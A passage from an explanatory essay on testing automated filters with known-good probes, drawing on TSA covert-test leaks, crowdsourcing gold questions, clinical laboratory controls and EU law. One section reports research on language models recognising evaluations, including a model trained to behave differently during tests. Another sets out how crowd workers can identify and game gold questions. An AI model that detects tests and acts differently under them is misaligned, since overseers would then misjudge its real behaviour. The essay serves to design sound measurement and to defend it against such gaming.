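Some of the leaks were ordinary gossip. In early 2004, undercover teams tested screeners from Jackson, Mississippi, who were working temporarily at two nearby airports. According to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*, the screeners returned to Jackson and told colleagues what the testers looked like and where the testers had hidden the weapons. The teams tested Jackson next. The Associated Press reported that somebody in San Francisco warned checkpoint managers when inspectors arrived.

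A larger leak happened in April 2006, while government inspectors were partway through tests at 14 airports. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) traces the leak to a warning that began among airport security staff. A TSA office forwarded it to about 388 employees, with a description of one tester and of the team's altered boarding passes. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it. Nobody told the inspectors, who still had 11 airports to test. TSA denied intending to tip people off.

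The best numerical evidence comes from GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA had local airport staff and a headquarters team run the same test scenarios, expecting similar results. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. At passenger checkpoints, screeners did better in the local tests than in the headquarters tests in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results each time. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet TSA's standard. The rates are classified.

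GAO's investigators found some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests stood at the checkpoint during them, as he usually did. At another, a screener said staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

The local tests may also have been easier. About 80 teams built their own fake bombs and packed their own bags, using some materials they had bought themselves, and TSA officials said such differences affect how hard an item is to find. TSA reported the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance, so managers had a reason to prefer easy tests, though GAO didn't find that any of them deliberately chose easy items. A manager testing a payment filter could similarly get a good score by sending only repeat orders from regular customers.

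### Crowd workers who count

Companies pay crowd workers to do small online tasks, such as labelling texts, and mix in "gold questions" with known answers to check their work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way of choosing them for people who label data for language models. Workers who cooperate can identify these seeded cases without a tip-off. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, designed a system for doing it:

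1. A browser plug-in turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server.
2. The server counts how often each question has appeared, treating nearly identical ones as the same.
3. Some questions turn out to be much more common than the rest. These are probably gold questions, because a small set has to serve every worker.
4. The plug-in highlights them, and workers can answer those carefully and rush the others.

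In one example, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 gold questions. Every worker gets ten gold questions in an opening quiz and one more on each later page. By the end of the job, a gold question has appeared at least 14 times on average, compared with three times for an ordinary one.

The researchers simulated the attack using records of a real job with 230 workers. If all of them had taken part, they could have ignored about half of the questions once the server had enough data. Their accuracy on the gold questions would have fallen by about 4% but stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. If only a tenth of the workers had taken part, they would have saved hardly any time.

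Real workers may exploit the gold questions they recognise less than simulated workers do. In a live trial with 244 workers, those whose plug-in marked every gold question spent more time on the marked questions but the same time overall, and did no worse on the rest. But the researchers supplied the plug-in, so the workers knew about the experiment.

Scheduled probes are even easier to recognise. Each of the shop's 60 test cases reaches the filter 168 times a week, while most real orders arrive once. A vendor that looked for duplicates could find all 60 within a day.

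### AI models that recognise tests

A filter built on a language model might recognise a test from the text alone. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best about 89%. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so current models are probably better still.

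This measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it notices a test unprompted and acts on it. Studies of behaviour have mixed results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

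It isn't obvious whether a filter that recognises probes would reject them more or less often than real cases. A model trained to be cautious might reject more cases when they look like tests, and known-good probes would then overstate how often it wrongly rejects real ones.

### What recognition does to the numbers

If a filter wrongly rejects a share *p* of good cases, but recognises a share *q* of the probes and waves them through, the rejection rate among the probes will be

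(1 − *q*)*p*.

If the filter recognises half of the probes and lets them through, a true wrongful-rejection rate of 10% appears as 5%. By the rule of three, 300 probes with no rejections normally put the rate below about 1%, but if half of them were recognised, the limit rises to about 2%. If an allow-list covers every probe, the results give no information about the rate, however many probes are sent.

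If a filter rejects recognised probes at some other rate *r*, the formula becomes (1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*. With *p* at 10%, *q* at one half and *r* at 20%, the filter would reject 15% of the probes.

There are two practical ways to estimate *q*. If people review the cases, the operator can ask them to flag any they suspect of being tests, as Houston's laboratory does. Some flags will be lucky guesses. If reviewers flag a share *f* of the probes and a share *g* of real cases, then

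*q* ≈ (*f* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

With 30% of probes and 5% of real cases flagged, *q* is about 26%. This assumes that reviewers report their suspicions honestly.

The other way works for software too. The operator sends a new, secret set of probes as difficult as the old one. If the filter rejects 40 of 500 secret probes but only 20 of 500 old ones, the old set shows half the true rate, so *q* is about 50%. Because of chance, *q* could plausibly be anything from about 16% to 70% with these numbers.

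The operator can then divide the observed rate by 1 − *q* to get the true one. But this works only if recognised probes are no harder or easier than the others. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 known-good probes. Half are easy, and the filter would reject 2% of them if it didn't recognise any. Half are hard, and it would reject 18%. The true rate for the whole set is 10%, and in every row below the filter recognises 500 probes:

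| Probes the filter recognises | Rejected, of 1,000 | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 80% of the hard ones, 20% of the easy ones | 26 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| All the hard ones | 10 | 1% | 2% |
| All the easy ones | 90 | 9% | 18% |

Hard probes are probably easier to recognise, because someone has to invent an unusual story for them. If they are, the corrected rate will be too low. Estimating *q* separately for easy and hard probes fixes the second row. The hard probes' rate of 3.6% becomes 18% after dividing by 0.2, and the easy probes' rate of 1.6% becomes 2% after dividing by 0.8. Separate estimates can't fix the third row, because the filter recognises every hard probe there, so the probes can't measure how it treats hard cases.

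### Outsiders who map the filter

Harmless-looking cases can also help people get past a filter. Suppose a shop blocks payments above a secret limit between $1 and $1,024. A thief can find the limit to the nearest dollar in about ten payments by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. Matched pairs reveal similar information because they show which single change turns an acceptance into a rejection.

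This danger was part of why one of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible at first. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model has written anything. It does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers, but not to other categories, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic says it chose the billed categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. If any classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already written.

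For honest testers, the cost depends mostly on the length of the probes. At an invented price of $10 per million input tokens, a tester would pay $2 for 1,000 refused questions of 200 tokens each, and $1,000 for 1,000 refused programming tasks of 100,000 tokens each. The higher price might make an unpaid researcher give up, but it probably wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker. Charging for refused requests also makes customers pay for the filter's mistakes, including the ones they are trying to report.

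Bans may be a bigger obstacle. An honest tester who sends hundreds of similar requests, changing one detail at a time, looks much like an attacker, and Twitch repeatedly banned the bots in the audit described earlier. A company could refund charges and lift bans for testers who register. But registration tells the company which requests are tests, so the staff who know the testers' identities should be separate from those who run the filter. Refunding testers after they publish their results would avoid this problem for charges, though not for bans.

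### Which countermeasures work?

The best evidence supports keeping the probes away from the filter's own team. TSA's headquarters testers used the same scenarios as local staff and found more failures at checkpoints. They also had more training and used different test items, so the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The 2006 email also shows that having an outside team hold the tests doesn't help if too many people learn about them. A second TSA office now tells an airport's security director only just before its tests begin, runs them at several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round.

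Fresh cases drawn from real traffic remove the two most obvious clues, repetition and artificial content. After the Volkswagen case, EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests under normal driving conditions. In simulations, Checco and colleagues found that a larger set of gold questions slowed the attack, but raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added about 54% to the cost of the job. They thought generating a new question each time would be ideal, but didn't test it.

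Real material can lose its advantage if an AI model rewrites it. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with text from the model under test. The style of the model in the original conversation still affected whether the conversation looked like a test.

Rotating probes has had mixed results. After the leak in Jackson, TSA stopped scheduling tests at neighbouring airports close together in time, which closed that route for leaks. But when Checco and colleagues always chose the gold question that workers had seen least, it made no significant difference to the attack. Changing the order doesn't help much when the set is small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 100 for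 10,000 labels. A set large enough to estimate a worker's accuracy may still be too small to stay hidden.

Realistic metadata, such as account histories and arrival times, is worth having because people notice details like a reused bag, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Such metadata may help less against advanced AI models, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its context.

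A secret reserve set can reveal gaming, as the comparison of 500 old and 500 secret probes did, but it doesn't prevent it. The EPA took a similar approach to its new car tests. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are", an official said, according to Good Morning America. No study cited here measures how well a reserve works for filters. A reserve also becomes less secret with use, because a vendor can store every case it receives. The operator should therefore use only part of the reserve at a time, replace what it has used, and never give the failed cases to the team that tunes the filter. That team can get new examples of the same kind of failure instead.

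## How is a standing programme run, and what follows a failed probe?

If the team that tunes the filter mustn't see the probes, someone else has to own them. At Houston's crime laboratory, the quality division owns them and reports directly to executive management, according to Hundl and colleagues. The reporting line matters as much as the separation. A fraud manager whose bonus depends on low fraud losses has little reason to report that the filter rejects honest customers, so the results should also go to whoever answers for sales or customer service. A small firm can give the job to one person outside the filter team.

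The American rules for clinical laboratories, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, are a useful model for when to run the probes. A laboratory must test control samples at least once each day it tests patients' samples. For a yes-or-no test, it must include a negative and a positive control, in effect a known-good and a known-bad case. It must also run controls before resuming work after a complete change of reagents, major preventive maintenance or replacement of a critical part.

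For a filter, the equivalent changes are a new model, an edited rule, a moved threshold and a different data feed. People easily forget rules and thresholds because changing them doesn't require a software release. But the ride-hailing company Uber (2024) attributes up to 30% of its incidents to configuration changes, and tests them as well as code changes. The daily or hourly runs are for changes that nobody announces. A missed run should also set off an alarm, because otherwise a broken timer looks the same as a healthy filter.

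### Tagging and clean-up

Probes that go through the whole service leave records behind. The shop's 100 fresh probe orders a day would be about 1% of its orders. Unless the shop removed them from its records, they would distort its sales figures and add fictitious customers to the training data for the next version of the filter.

Uber attaches a label to every test request, and the label stays with it so that analysts can later exclude the request from metrics and logs. This works well for testing software, but a filter could also read the label. It is safer for the programme's owner to keep a private list of case numbers and remove those cases from the statistics and training data after the filter has decided. The Houston laboratory's case-management system hides test cases from everyone outside the quality division. Its case managers also act as intermediaries between the people requesting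 an analysis and the analysts, an arrangement that Thompson and Casarez consider necessary for blind testing.

A programme needs to plan for side effects before it sends the first probe. Houston's fake fingerprint cases use the prints of staff volunteers, which the local police database holds under false names. State and federal databases hold the volunteers' prints under their real names, so the division invents only burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, for which examiners search only the local database.

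A shop has to cancel its test orders before dispatch and refund the card payments. An employer should withdraw a fictitious applicant before it takes an interview slot from a real one. These steps are harder to forget if each probe has a closing date and a person responsible for closing it.

### From a failed probe to a remedy

When a probe fails, the operator has six things to do:

1. Repeat the probe and check that its stored answer is still right.
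2. Find the stage that rejected it.
3. Decide whether to suspend the filter, send the affected cases to people, or leave it running.
4. Find out when the fault began.
5. Re-run the real cases that the filter has rejected since then.
6. Tell the people affected, and compensate them.

For the first two steps, Uber runs each test against the changed software and, at the same time, against the current version, which it calls a placebo. If only the changed software fails, the change probably caused the failure. If both fail, either the test or the live service is broken. An operator that keeps the previous version of its filter can make the same comparison. If a test passes fewer than 90% of its placebo runs, Uber stops it from blocking releases and alerts the team that owns it. Uber exempts its most important tests from this rule, which is sensible because a probe that fails only sometimes may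 have found an intermittent fault.

A clinical laboratory must withhold patients' results until its controls pass. A milder response is to have people decide the affected cases. In August 2015, for example, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

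Laboratory rules differ on how far back to look after a failed control. An American laboratory must evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. An international standard asks laboratories to re-examine only "relevant" samples, according to Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*. Even the American rule may not go back far enough. QCNet, a site about laboratory quality control, explains that small faults can escape several checks, so most of the bad results may date from before the last check that passed. The operator of a filter can go back well beyond the last clean run, because re-running stored cases through the corrected filter takes little effort.

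The re-run should cover everyone the filter rejected, whether or not they complained. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan's review covered fraud cases in which nobody had appealed, and that the state reversed most of them.

Correcting individual wrongful rejections doesn't prevent new ones if the cause remains. Meta keeps banks of images that break its rules, and its systems automatically remove copies of them. One bank wrongly included a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, reports that 215 users appealed against the removals and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. The Board recommended a limit on the time between flagging a bank entry for re-review and removing it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case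 Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the root causes of false positives.

Operators should compensate wrongly rejected people automatically where possible. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for people the state's system had wrongly accused (University of Michigan, 2024). The faulty period had ended more than eight years earlier. Only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed a claim, according to the MIRS news report *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. An operator that knows whom it rejected can usually contact those people directly and pay them without requiring a form.

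### An invented example

The online shop from earlier sections receives about 9,000 good orders a day. Suppose 40 of them come from houses that have a name but no number. The shop's weekly probes go through its real checkout.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 5 March, 14:00 | The shop's supplier of address data changes its format without notice. The filter now treats an address without a house number as incomplete, and rejects such orders if they exceed £50, as about half do. |
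| Monday 9 March, 10:00 | One of the week's five probes from this group fails. The alarm needs two failures, so the shop only logs it. |
| Monday 16 March, 10:00 | Three of five new probes fail, and fail again on both repeats. |
| 11:00 | The same orders pass when a tester adds a house number. They also pass without one when the filter uses stored address data, so the fault is in the live feed. |
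| 14:00 | The shop starts sending all orders rejected for an incomplete address to its reviewers. |
| Tuesday 17 March | The logs show the first rejection of this kind just after 14:00 on 5 March. The shop re-runs all 251 such orders with corrected address data. The filter accepts 223 and still rejects 28. |
| Wednesday 18 March | The supplier repairs the feed, and ten new probes above £50 pass. The shop writes to the 223 customers, apologises, offers them the original price and adds a £10 voucher. |
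| Monday 23 March | The programme's owner reports to the managing director. The shop adds a house without a number to its daily test purchases, and asks the supplier to announce changes in future. |

The choice made at 14:00 on 16 March came from comparing three options. Leaving the fault alone would have lost about 20 good orders a day, or £300 if each brings a profit of £15. Accepting every order with an incomplete address would have let in two or three frauds a day, or about £500 in losses if each costs £200. Reviewing all 23 orders by hand, at five minutes each, takes less than two hours.

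If the shop had gone back only to 9 March, the last run that didn't raise an alarm, it would have missed about 78 of the 223 customers. That run had still logged a failure, which was the clue that the fault was older.

### Costs and objections

Reviewers spend time on cases that aren't real. If the shop adds four seeded orders to the 200 its staff review each day, they lose about 20 minutes. Materials need not be expensive. In 2018, Houston spent about $28,000 on open tests for its analysts and only slightly more on supplies for blind cases. Staff time to prepare the cases is the larger expense.

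Some people object to deceiving staff. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020), which draws on a 2018 meeting of laboratory directors and quality managers, describes cultural as well as logistical obstacles. An employer can reduce the deception by telling everyone that the programme exists and hiding only which cases are tests, as Houston does. It should also promise to use failures to correct procedures before it considers disciplining anyone. Houston's analysts also benefit from the programme, because the results give them evidence of their reliability when they testify in court.

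Fictitious identities are a more serious legal problem. An operator can agree to receive false applications, but it can't agree on behalf of a card issuer, credit-reference agency or government database that also receives the details. Sending them false details may break their terms of service or the law, even if the tester means no harm. Houston had permission from the police officers whose names it used and from the administrators of the fingerprint database. An operator without such permission can use volunteers with their own documents, or stop the test before the case leaves its own systems.

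Fraud controls may ban the test accounts, as Twitch's did. If a banned account behaved like an ordinary customer's, the ban is itself a wrongful rejection, and the operator should investigate it before exempting the account.

The hardest objection to answer is that passing probes can give false reassurance. A manager who sees "all probes passed" every morning may start to ignore complaints. The daily report can at least show the upper limit on the wrongful-rejection rate, the groups that no probe covers, and when the filter last changed. If justified complaints increase while the probes keep passing, the operator should suspect the probes.

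### When to reduce or end a programme

A long run of passed probes is a weak reason to stop sending them. The repeal of the American blind-specimen rule showed this in the case of missed drugs. The filter may be able to distinguish probes from real cases, or it may have changed since most of the results came in.

It is better to cut back one group at a time and estimate how many more customers each cut would wrongly reject. If the shop tested houses without numbers every four weeks instead of every week, it would send 195 fewer probes a year. By the formula for the expected delay, a fault like the one in March would then last about 20 days on average instead of 5, and the shop would wrongly reject about 300 more customers. If such a fault happens once a year, the cut isn't worth making. If it happens once in 20 years, the cut adds an average of about 15 wrongly rejected customers a year and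 is probably reasonable.

An operator can end the whole programme when it retires the filter, when people decide every case without seeing the filter's verdict, or when another check would reveal the same errors just as quickly for the same groups. If it stops for any other reason, it should keep the probes on file and state in advance what would restart the programme, such as a new vendor or a rise in successful complaints.

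### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises from reporting error rates, and otherwise requires only "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, criticised the term "accuracy" as vague. Literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when few posts break the rules, because a filter that removes nothing is 99% accurate if 1% of posts break them.

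The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the duty more specific. Platforms must now report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of bad content caught) for each type of moderation system, and the largest platforms must break the figures down by language. The false-positive rate, here the wrongful-rejection rate, appears only in a list of examples that platforms may add. Platforms can choose their method but must describe it. The largest platforms report every six months. Others report once a year, and their 2026 reports are due by the end of February 2027.

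The three required figures could reveal the wrongful-rejection rate. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *t* recall, the share of bad posts is

*b* = (1 − *A*) / (*t*(1 − *P*)/*P* + 1 − *t*),

and the earlier formula then gives the wrongful-rejection rate, *w*. With an accuracy of 99.8% and precision and recall of 90%, *b* is 1% and *w* is about 0.1%. This works only if the platform calculates all three from the same representative sample of posts. The template asks for figures "for automatically removed content", and a platform that measures accuracy on removed posts alone simply gets its precision again.

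The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits. Zornetta (2026) considers these one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose. An auditor could send known-good posts through a platform's filters, but the Act doesn't require it.

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. It doesn't list content moderation, and its credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state how they measured it, and monitor performance after sale. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them.

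These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in effect postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not it changes. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring filter for years without having to meet these duties.

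Forthcoming guidance and technical standards could still change what operators have to test. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service.

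Neither EU law currently requires known-good probes, but rules in other fields do, including those for cryptographic modules, drug tests of American federal employees and American clinical laboratories. The clinical rules come closest to describing a full operating cycle, since they cover the schedule, changes to the equipment, the response to a failure and the search through earlier results. They also require laboratories to test controls the same way as patients' specimens, and to rotate the work among everyone who performs the test.
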